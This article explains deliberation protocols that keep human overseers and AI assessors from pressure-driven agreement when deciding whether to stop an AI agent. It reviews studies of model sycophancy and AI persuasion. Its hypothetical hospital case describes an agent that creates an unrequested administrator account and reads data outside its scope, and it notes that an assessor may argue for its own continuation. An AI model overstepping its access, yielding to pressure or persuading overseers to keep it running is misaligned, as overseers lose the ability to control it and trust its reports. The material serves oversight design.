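# Deliberation protocols that guard against pressure-driven agreement in oversight decisions

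## What pressure-driven agreement is and why it spoils an oversight decision

An oversight decision is a decision to approve, continue, restrict or stop what an AI system is doing. The overseer is the person who makes that decision and is accountable for it. Overseers often discuss a case beforehand with an AI assessor, a model that gives its own view of the case. The assessor may be the system under review or a separate one. A deliberation protocol is a set of rules for that discussion.

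The rules exist because two parties can reach agreement without either having learned anything. An overseer with a dozen more cases waiting may give in after the AI assessor repeats its view four times, or the model may give in because the overseer sounds sure. Pressure-driven agreement occurs when one party yields to insistence, authority, fluency or fatigue rather than to evidence or a better argument. It is hard to catch because two assessors giving the same verdict looks like the best result an overseer could hope for.

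### Why the two should talk at all

One could avoid the problem by forbidding the conversation. A small piece of game theory shows what that would cost.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that serves a human without being sure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, wait for approval or shut itself down. They showed that it loses nothing by waiting for a rational human, because if that human switches it off, it learns that the action would have been bad.

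In that game the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption, and its File Deletion example shows what changes. A human wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Code that suits the machine earns 3 points on version 1.0 and 5 on the faster version 2.0. Old code on the new version fails gracefully and loses 1 point, while new code on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5. Not running the code earns 0.

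If the assistant always waits and the two never communicate, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 7/4, the most they can earn without communicating. If they tell each other what they know, they can run the code only when it is compatible with the human's machine, and the average rises to 2. But if the human simply adopts the assistant's view and ignores what she knows about her own machine, they earn only half a point on average, less than if she had not asked.

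Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can take every decision herself at no loss. Likewise, a human who can tell the assistant everything she has observed could leave the decisions to it. The reason to have the human decide must therefore come from outside the model. In the model, human and assistant want exactly the same thing, which an overseer cannot assume of a system under review. The effects of limited communication are also harder to predict than those of full communication. In one of their constructions, giving the assistant a single extra message takes it from always waiting for the human to almost never waiting.

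### Learning from the other party and yielding to it

Social psychologists have terms for the difference between the human who adds the assistant's fact to her own and the human who just goes along. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as influence to accept what another person conveys "as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform to what another person expects. They added that the two usually occur together, which is most of the difficulty in telling them apart. But either can occur without the other. People say things they disbelieve in order to fit in, and they accept facts from opponents they have no wish to please.

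Their experiment separated the two by holding the information constant. Students matched lines by length while lights on a panel showed what three other participants had supposedly answered. The experimenters controlled the lights, and on 24 trials the supposed answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students who took the test as separate individuals went along with the wrong answer 5.92 times on average. Other students saw the same lights but heard that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, yet they went along 12.47 times. Deutsch and Gerard saw little reason to think the prize made the others' answers more believable, since the participants were strangers who all had cause to answer correctly anyway. Seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition volunteered that they had felt an obligation to the others, while none of those tested as individuals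 did.

A similar design works on language models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six models a private preference in a vote over which fruit to display in a room, told them that other voters preferred the other fruit, and then varied one sentence of the prompt. Four of the six switched to the other voters' choice more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. A fifth, GPT-5.1, barely reacted to the named ballot but did react when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Since a named ballot gives no information about the fruit, the experiment shows that models respond to social circumstances. It doesn't show how much accuracy they lose as a result, because the choice had no right answer.

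*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer to showing the harm. It examines trials in which a model's own information and the information from others cancel exactly, so a model that treats others' views only as information should have a confidence of 0.5. In an investment task with little uncertainty, the models' confidence was at that level, and they chose in line with their own information more often than not. In a legal task with much more uncertainty, they leaned towards the others. The evidence is preliminary, but it matches Deutsch and Gerard's hypothesis about people that the less sure someone is, the more both informational and normative influence will move them. This matters for oversight because the cases that reach an overseer tend to be uncertain.

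Either the AI assessor or the overseer can yield. When the assessor yields, it is usually called sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to shift its stated view towards what the user believes or wants. When the overseer yields and the AI's advice is wrong, the result is overreliance. Researchers have measured both, and neither is rare. A model that never changed its view would not solve the problem, because it would also ignore an overseer who had seen something it had not. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes separating factual sycophancy from useful updating as a goal nobody has yet reached.

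### A hospital database and an account nobody asked for

Partway through migrating a hospital's billing database, an AI agent creates an administrator account that nobody asked for. The account may be a harmless by-product of the migration, or the agent may be giving itself access that its task does not require. The overseer must decide whether to let the agent continue.

The overseer and the AI assessor know only about the account, and both put the odds that the agent is acting within its instructions at 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 mean five chances that the claim is true for every one that it is false, which is a probability of 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83.

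Each then finds evidence the other has not seen. The overseer finds that the agent has read data outside the scope of the migration. The AI assessor finds a change ticket, the record in which an IT department approves a change to its systems. The weight of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The updated odds are the previous odds multiplied by this ratio.

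The out-of-scope read has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the overseer's odds from 5:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 0.60. The change ticket has a ratio of 4, which raises the AI assessor's odds from 5:1 to 20:1, a probability of 0.95. Each of these is a position, meaning a recorded verdict with a probability attached. If the two items are independent given the truth, anyone who has both should multiply the starting odds by both ratios, which gives 5 × 0.3 × 4 = 6, or odds of 6:1 and a probability of 0.86.

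The same calculation is easier to follow with whole cases. Suppose an unrequested account turns up in 600 migrations, 500 with an agent inside its instructions and 100 with an agent outside them. If 6% of the first group and 20% of the second also involve an out-of-scope read, a ratio of 0.3, that leaves 30 cases and 20 cases. If a ticket exists in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, a ratio of 4, then 12 of the 30 cases and 2 of the 20 have one. The remaining cases are 6 to 1 in favor of the agent being inside its instructions.

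The overseer also needs to know how sure to be before letting the agent continue. In this case, wrongly letting it continue does 9 units of harm and wrongly stopping it does 1. If p is the probability that the agent is acting within its instructions, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − p) for continuing and p for stopping. Continuing has less expected harm only when p is above 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1.

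| Evidence counted | Odds of acting within instructions | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 5 to 1 | 0.83 | Stop |
| Out-of-scope read only (the overseer) | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | Stop |
| Change ticket only (the AI assessor) | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | Continue |
| Both items | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | Stop |

Honest pooling stops the agent. An overseer who yields to the AI assessor's 0.95 lets it run, and expects a cost of about 0.43 from doing so. On all the evidence that the two of them hold, the expected cost is 1.29, against 0.86 for stopping. Nobody lied, and the AI assessor's figure was correct for what it had seen. The pooled answer was simply neither party's opening position. (Nor was it the midpoint, 0.78, so splitting the difference would not have found it either.)

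The overseer's move is larger than the ticket warrants. Going from odds of 1.5:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 0.95, multiplies the odds by 13.3, while the ticket warrants a factor of 4. The extra factor of 3.3 exactly cancels the out-of-scope read, so an overseer who moves this far has accepted the ticket and also discarded her own evidence. A move to 0.86 would have been a supported change, meaning a change of position no larger than the evidence or corrected error cited for it warrants.

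If the AI assessor instead yields and drops to 0.60, the agent correctly stops, but only because wrongly continuing is so much worse than wrongly stopping. If the loss from wrongly continuing were 4 rather than 9, the threshold for continuing would be 0.80. Pooling would then let the agent continue, while the sycophantic answer would halt a legitimate migration. The overseer may also mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user with no confirmation bias, if she believes the AI's reply is independent of what she told it. Here the overseer would count the out-of-scope read twice, and her odds would fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 0.31, without any new evidence.

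Two of the assumptions in this arithmetic are questionable. One is independence. If the ticket turns out to authorise the read, the read no longer counts against the agent, the odds return to 20 to 1, and continuing is right. If the agent filed the ticket itself, the ticket may be worthless as evidence, which would lower the odds to 1.5 to 1. The two parties can settle which of these holds by showing each other what they found, but not by repeating their estimates of 0.60 and 0.95.

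The other assumption is that the ratios are known, and here they are stipulated. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* notes that such quantities are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. It uses Bayesian updating, which is the multiplication above, as a standard for whether a shift is warranted, without claiming that models reason that way. *BASIL* (2025) applies the standard by measuring how much a model's distance from the Bayesian answer changes once the prompt includes the user's opinion. Rough ratios are often good enough for a decision. With the read at 0.3, continuing would make sense only if the ticket's ratio were above 6. With the ticket at 4, the read's ratio would have to be at least 0.45.

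### Why honest reasoners converge, and why convergence proves little

Agreement is arguably a good sign, because it can show that two parties have combined their evidence. Suppose the overseer and the AI assessor tell each other only their odds, 1.5 to 1 and 20 to 1. Suppose also that each knows the other started from 5 to 1, reasons correctly, reports honestly and holds a separate item of evidence. The AI assessor can divide 1.5 by 5 to work out that the overseer's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, then multiply its own 20 by that. The overseer can work out in the same way that the AI assessor's evidence has a ratio of 4, and multiply 1.5 by that. Both now give odds of 6 to 1, though neither has mentioned a ticket or a read.

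Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then their current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such people can reach agreement by repeatedly announcing their probabilities and revising them. If the possible information is finite, their probabilities will match after finitely many rounds. Roughly, someone who holds firm after hearing a contrary probability reveals that her evidence could withstand it, and the other person has to take that into account, until the announcements reveal nothing new.

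These conditions are demanding for a person and a language model. One is a shared starting point. If the overseer wrongly believed that the AI assessor had started from odds of 2 to 1, she would read its 20 to 1 as evidence with a ratio of 10, arrive at 15 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and let the agent run. Her decision would be wrong even though nobody had pressured her. The parties must also say what they think and trust each other's reports, which sycophancy directly undermines. Finally, they must update correctly. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and studies often find that language models depart from the Bayesian answer.

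His paper also has a coin example that is more relevant to oversight than the theorem. Two people who have no idea how a coin is weighted watch it being tossed. One sees a single toss land heads, and the other sees three heads and a tail. Both should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. A listener who hears only "2/3" cannot tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and so cannot tell how far to move their own estimate.

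The later *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a weaker requirement, a kind of calibration. Roughly, each party's stated probabilities must match how often the claims turn out true, even within the cases where the other party has just given a particular figure. Over enough cases, parties who meet this condition reach approximate agreement on most of them without losing accuracy. However, the worst-case bound is 2,000 rounds for agreement to within 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, and an overseer with a billing migration on hold has time for perhaps three.

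Even when every condition holds, the agreed figure may be poor. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give an example that amounts to two fair coins. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and they must estimate the probability that the coins differ. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately, though they would know the answer if they pooled what they saw. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the parties' information has diminishing returns, meaning that each item is worth less to someone who already has the other. The coins are the opposite case, since each is worthless alone. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had found such failures to be rare, but their finding concerns parties who announce exact probabilities. If one coin had a 51% chance of heads, the person who saw the other coin would announce 0.51 or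 0.49, and that exact figure would reveal what she saw, whereas an overseer's "about half" would not.

It is also nearly impossible to spot a bad agreement from the stated probabilities alone. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of an exchange between two perfectly rational parties, provided that neither claims complete certainty and then meets with disagreement. One party may never change its estimate while the other's moves up and down before finally matching it, as can happen in a conversation with a real expert. Their 1982 paper had already shown that two rational parties can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree, which from outside looks just like exhaustion.

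In the transcript of the bad outcome at the hospital, the overseer gives 0.60, the AI assessor gives 0.95, and the overseer then gives 0.95. These numbers could come from an honest exchange in which the AI assessor showed her that the ticket authorised the read, or from her agreeing because she was tired. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each party had seen beforehand and what changed the overseer's mind.

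### The steps of the protocol

1. The overseer and the AI assessor each record a first assessment (position, reasons and evidence) before seeing anyone else's.
2. They exchange views under rules that fix the order, what each discloses and how many rounds they have.
3. Whoever changes position cites the evidence or the corrected error behind the change.
4. A second model, a further AI model brought in for the purpose, argues against the position that is winning.
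5. A log keeps every change of position together with the reason given for it.
6. The overseer applies a decision rule, chosen in advance, to what the parties recorded.

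## How AI models and human overseers give way under pressure

Either the AI assessor or the human overseer can give way under pressure, and a safeguard for one can make the other more likely to do so. For example, instructing the assessor to hold its position when challenged helps if the assessor tends to give way, but it puts more pressure on an overseer who tends to give way herself. The overseer therefore needs some idea of who is more likely to give way before she chooses safeguards. Experiments on models and on people offer some guidance, though none involved a real decision to shut down an AI system.

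### Arguing with a model for 25 turns

In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued with seven language models for up to 25 turns. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user as a sincere person with a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user spoke one sentence at a time, had to offer something new each turn and could never concede. It chose each move from 23 fallacies plus flat disagreement. It could adapt to the tested model's replies but could not see that model's reasoning.

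Each tested model went through 200 of these conversations. Half began with a question that assumed a false fact, and half with a question that assumed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as judge and scored every reply from 0 (collapse) to 4 (firmly correct). A reply counted as a collapse only if the model asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Apologising, dropping the subject or agreeing for the sake of argument did not count.

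The models collapsed within 5 turns in 0% to 57% of conversations, and within 25 turns in 20% to 97%, depending on the model and the kind of question. These ranges leave out one model without chat training, which mostly repeated itself. The table shows how often the most and the least resistant of the four commercial models had collapsed by each point.

| Model and kind of false belief | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns | 25 turns |
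|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false fact | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotype | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false fact | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotype | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |

Oversight disputes resemble the false facts more than the stereotypes, because they are usually over something like whether a ticket covers an account. Tang and colleagues suspect that models do better on stereotypes because training penalises models for endorsing them, but doesn't similarly teach models to stand by a correct fact when a user keeps objecting.

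The collapse rates also limit how much an overseer can learn from an assessor's agreement once somebody has argued for it. If a model always ends up agreeing with a user who is right, which is a generous assumption, and agrees with a user who is wrong 25% of the time, its agreement is four times as likely when the user is right. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as for the hospital's change ticket. On the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra's ratio is roughly 4 after five turns and about 1.5 after 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro's is about 2 after five turns and 1.1 after ten, when the overseer learns almost nothing from its agreement. Questions about traffic lights are only a rough stand-in for oversight, so the exact ratios may not apply there, but every model in the experiment collapsed more often as the conversation went on.

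Four of the models expose a reasoning trace, the working text produced before the answer. Tang and colleagues used another model to read the traces from the turns on which these four gave way. It found the correct position still present in 50% to 89% of them, depending on the model and the kind of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro still held its position at turn 9 but gave way at turn 12 in response to flat disagreement. Its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

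Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The traces are evidence against simple ignorance in those cases, but a trace may not fully explain what produced an answer, so the traces can't establish that the model made a choice. Reading the assessor's trace gives an overseer a useful but partial check. On false facts, the correct position was missing from half of Claude Sonnet 5's collapse traces.

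Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. The tested model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns on which the simulated user made one, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 20.0% for bad logic and 21.6% for flat disagreement. Bad logic therefore worked no better than offering no argument, while appeals to credibility worked slightly better. On false facts, complaining of feeling stupid or dismissed was most effective, weakening the reply 80.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for citing a supposedly trusted source. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic. It may have made emotional appeals when the model was already giving way, in which case these figures overstate the effect of the appeals themselves.

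The experiment has other limits. A real overseer might be less inventive than the simulated user, and inventiveness affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts within five turns of adaptive pressure, but on only 20% when the challenges came from a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies and was one of the models under test. A human annotator checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

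Tang and colleagues also count a model that never gave the correct answer as having collapsed on the first turn. This inflates the 57% at the top of the five-turn range, which comes from two small Olmo models that got 37 of the 100 questions wrong at first. They had given way on 20 of the 63 they initially got right. The counting rule makes little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 94 right at first and eventually gave way on 91.

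By contrast, the strict definition of collapse understates how often models give way, because it misses partial retreats. In 35 of its conversations about false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed, but its position weakened markedly in 31 of them, and in 21 the correct fact disappeared from at least one weakened reply. Similarly, an AI assessor that stopped mentioning the change ticket would not count as having collapsed. Finally, the user was always wrong, so a model that ignored everything the user said would have earned a perfect score.

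### Which challenges work on models

SPINE extends SYCON Bench, a five-turn test that *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) applied to 17 models. The paper introduced the "turn of flip", the average first turn at which a model departs from the position it should hold, and the "number of flips", how often it reverses itself. In the debate scenario, the user kept disagreeing without giving reasons, so the model received no new information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still reversed itself an average of 2.63 times per conversation, while o3-mini almost never did.

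Hong and colleagues also found that telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason as a third person called Andrew raised its turn of flip from 2.44 to 4.56 in debates, but only from 1.45 to 1.46 on false facts. Overseers therefore can't assume that a prompt that steadies a model in one kind of dispute will steady it in another.

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to ten models and pushed back four times in a fixed order: mild confusion, a restatement of the user's view, a personal anecdote, and open doubt about the AI's credibility. They tracked how many answers survived each challenge because an average can hide the point at which a model gives way. On 897 diagnostic cases with open-ended answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its original diagnosis through all four challenges 94.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5 and 4.7% for Claude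 Haiku 4.5.

The models did much worse on 1,000 research questions that they had to answer with yes, no or maybe. Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest and kept 49.7% of its answers, while GPT-5 kept 17.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that having few answers to choose from leaves a model less room to qualify and defend its view. If so, that is a problem for oversight, where the answer is usually "continue" or "stop". But the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the format may not be the whole cause.

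On the diagnostic cases, the Gemini models and OpenAI's reasoning models generally had their biggest drop at the personal anecdote, while the Claude models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had theirs at the first sign of confusion. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, which may have hurt them. The challenges always came in the same order, so it is unclear whether the anecdote's effect came from its content or from its position as the third challenge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as the judge of whether an answer had changed, the biggest drop came one challenge later for most models outside the Claude family.

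The most relevant finding for an overseer is that, on the research questions, all ten models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as user pressure overriding the model's own evidence. Part of the gap may instead arise because OpenAI's models tended to answer "maybe" and stick to it, and a "maybe" is hard to argue against even when it is wrong. Either way, an overseer can't treat an assessor's change of mind as a sign that its first answer was mistaken.

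The wording of a reply is also not a reliable sign of whether a model gave way. Models that kept their answer and models that changed it both told the user "you're right". Gemini models tended to follow this with "but" and a defence of the original answer, while Claude models tended to continue with "and" and give a new answer.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on multiple-choice questions that each had answered correctly, sending eight kinds of challenge in random order to control for order. GPT-OSS-120B changed 30 of its 621 correct answers at some point, and Claude 4.5 changed 347 of its 664. Naming a specific wrong answer and asking what the model thought of it was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective on most models. An appeal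 to what most people think worked well on Claude 4.5 and poorly on the GPT models.

When a model did change its answer, it most often stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the correct one. That recovery requires the conversation to continue, but an overseer who wants agreement will stop arguing once she has it, while the model is still wrong. She could not rely on the model's confidence to reveal the error either. Li and colleagues measured confidence by the probabilities that models assigned to their answers, and found that it averaged 96.1% and barely differed between right and wrong answers.

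Tang and colleagues found that emotion moved models most, while Li and colleagues found that naming a wrong answer did. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the simulated user in SPINE pressed a specific wrong answer in every conversation and added emotional appeals, whereas Li and colleagues' emotional challenge named no alternative. An overseer probably puts the most pressure on her assessor when she tells it what she thinks the answer is and then shows that its disagreement annoys or hurts her.

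The rankings of models are much less consistent across experiments. Claude models were among the least resistant in the medical and multiple-choice experiments, but in SPINE, Claude Sonnet 5 was the second most resistant commercial model, with Claude Sonnet 5 also serving as the judge. The experiments used different model versions and settings, so an organisation should test the assessor it uses.

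### How far an AI can move a person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the pressure AI can put on people, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

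In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and it took about 92 seconds to answer instead of less than one. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

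Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views shifted, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader was making things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The slowed AI differed in speed, length and number of claims, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone caused the difference in persuasion. If they did, false claims were about as useful to the persuader as true ones.

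The hospital case shows how a long reply could lead to a wrong decision even when every sentence in it is true. The overseer's odds are 1.5 to 1 when she reads the AI assessor's reply, which mentions the change ticket and, two paragraphs later, the IT department's approval of the work. The ticket is the approval, so she should multiply her odds by 4 only once. That gives a probability of 0.86, below the 0.90 she needs to let the agent continue, so she stops it. If she counts the ticket and the approval separately, her odds reach 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, and she lets the agent continue.

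The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading offers little protection in oversight, because the agent goes back to work as soon as the overseer approves.

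Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, however, were online volunteers rather than overseers. They had no responsibility for the policies under discussion, those policies had no verifiable right answer, and the AI was instructed to persuade. An overseer with logs to check should be harder to persuade. But an assessor can write long, dense replies without such instructions, and those replies seem to be what made the AI more persuasive than humans. Knowing the subject may not help an overseer much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

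### When professionals challenge a model

Management consultants are a closer comparison, because an overseer is also a professional examining a particular recommendation. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned its work. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants used the model to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and that the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

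GPT-4 rarely reconsidered its recommendation when challenged. It first added statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. Under further questioning, it combined claims about its own credibility with more arguments and more attempts to build rapport. A summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, also describes large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on volume.

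This is decent evidence about what GPT-4 wrote but much weaker evidence about what the consultants did. Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded, or "just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output, but Walsh doesn't report how many did. The sample size is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who challenged the model. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the researchers used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and he doubts that their task had a correct answer. His second point matters more, because there is nothing wrong with a model defending a reasonable recommendation.

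GPT-4 stuck to its answers with the consultants, while newer models gave way to a simulated user with worse arguments. One possible reason is the form of the challenge. Many of the consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its answer, which invites a defence, whereas the simulated user in SPINE told the model what the answer was. If this explanation is right, an overseer who asks why the ticket covers the new account will tend to get more arguments for the ticket, and one who declares that the agent is out of bounds will tend to get agreement. Either overseer would learn more by opening the ticket. The pattern is not universal, since the Claude models in the medical experiment gave way in response to mild confusion.

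### Being persuaded and not checking

An overseer can over-rely on an AI assessor by giving up evidence she has or by never looking for any. In the first case, she finds that the agent read data outside its scope and puts the probability that it is safe to run at 0.60, then raises it to 0.95 because the assessor argues for a higher number. In the second, she never opens the access log, sees 0.95 on the screen and approves. The agent runs in both cases, and the file looks the same afterwards.

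In Randazzo and colleagues' study, the consultants' checking set off the persuasion. People can also fail to check without being persuaded. BCG ran an experiment with 758 of its consultants, using GPT-4 and a business problem that had a right answer. The researchers expected the model to mislead anyone who relied on it completely, because it was likely to get the problem wrong.

The remedies for these two failures can conflict. An overseer who does not check needs to engage more with the case, but if she does this by questioning the AI assessor at length, she gets more exposure to what persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, which helps with both failures. At the hospital, this means opening the access log and finding out who filed the ticket.

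### Working out which way the pressure runs

Knowing who has more authority, who has a stake in the outcome, and who tires first helps to predict who will give way. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

A user's claim to be an expert mostly had little effect on models, but GPT-5.1 changed its votes when Bito and colleagues told it that the votes would count in a performance review. Power over the model may therefore matter more than credentials. The assessor can also hold authority, for instance where an organisation treats the model's verdict as the default and makes staff justify overriding it.

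None of these experiments varied whether the model had a stake in the outcome, so the advice on stakes rests on ordinary caution about interested parties. A model has no queue of cases to tire it, but Li and colleagues found that some models wavered or gave way late in the eight rounds, a pattern they call "reasoning fatigue".

The party more likely to yield can change within one conversation. At the hospital, the overseer has the authority, so at first the AI assessor is more likely to yield. But she also has a dozen more cases waiting, and by the fourth time the assessor repeats its view, she is more likely to yield. She needs protection against both.

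| Question | If the answer is the overseer | If the answer is the AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more authority? | The assessor may echo her. Get its view before it learns hers. | She may defer to it. Have her commit to a view before she reads its view. |
| Who has a stake in the outcome? | She may press for the answer she wants. Discount any agreement that follows. | It may argue for whatever keeps it running. Use a separate model and check its claims at the source. |
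| Who tires first? | She may accept whatever ends the discussion. Limit the rounds and the length of replies, or postpone the decision. | Its late answers may be worse than its early ones. Give a late change no weight unless new evidence explains it. |

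## Recording both assessments before any exchange

Because either party can give in to the other, the overseer and the AI assessor first work separately, filling out copies of the same short form. Each records a verdict, a probability, the reasons, the evidence consulted and what would change the verdict.

### Taking the two records

The overseer fills in her form before she sees any AI output about the case. This can be hard because she may first hear of the case from an automated alert. The alert at the hospital might read "suspicious account created", which already gives her an AI's verdict, instead of stating only the fact that "the migration agent created an administrator account".

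The AI assessor fills in its form in a fresh context. A model's context is the text it can read when it answers, which here should be only the case file and a fixed set of questions, with nothing the overseer has written. The questions need fixed wording because a question like "Why did the agent give itself access?" already contains the overseer's view.

Telling a model to ignore a person's view is not enough to keep its assessment independent. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote down their own diagnoses and then pasted them into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared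 with 3% when the AI had. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and on a small sample, but the gap is large. They also report that the doctor's input sometimes swayed the model even when its instructions were to disregard it. Doctors who took the AI's list as confirmation may often have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first also departed from the instructions, for example by not starting a new conversation for each case. Software should therefore start the new conversation, so that a tired overseer does not have to remember to.

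The assessor should answer several times, each time in a new context, because a single answer can be misleading. Everett and colleagues noticed that their system gave different doctors different diagnoses for the same case. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this instability in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with the first answer hidden and no new information. GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time. The questions were deliberately hard and the second prompt was worded slightly differently, but neither hard questions nor small changes in wording are unusual in oversight.

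The overseer should see every run, not just the average. If five runs gave probabilities from 0.70 to 0.97, they would fall on both sides of the 0.90 she needs to let the agent continue, so the assessor would have no settled verdict. Close agreement between runs shows only that the model is consistent, and five runs that all rely on the same change ticket provide only one piece of evidence.

Once both forms are complete, the software stamps them with the time and locks them, and only then shows each party the other's. Either party can correct a mistake later, but only by adding a new entry. (Locked records also make it possible to combine the two judgements without any discussion, which is the approach of *Beyond AI advice* (2026).)

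At the hospital, the two forms might look like this.

| Field | Overseer | AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Stop | Continue |
| Probability that the agent is acting within its instructions | 0.60 | 0.95 (middle of five runs, which range from 0.92 to 0.97) |
| Reasons | The agent read data that the migration did not require | The IT department approved a change that appears to cover the account |
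| Evidence consulted | The account's details and the access log | The account's details and the change ticket |
| What would change the verdict | Evidence at least 6 times as probable if the agent is within its instructions, such as an approval that covers the data it read | Evidence with a likelihood ratio below 0.45, such as activity that the ticket does not cover |
| Time recorded | 10:05 | 10:09 |

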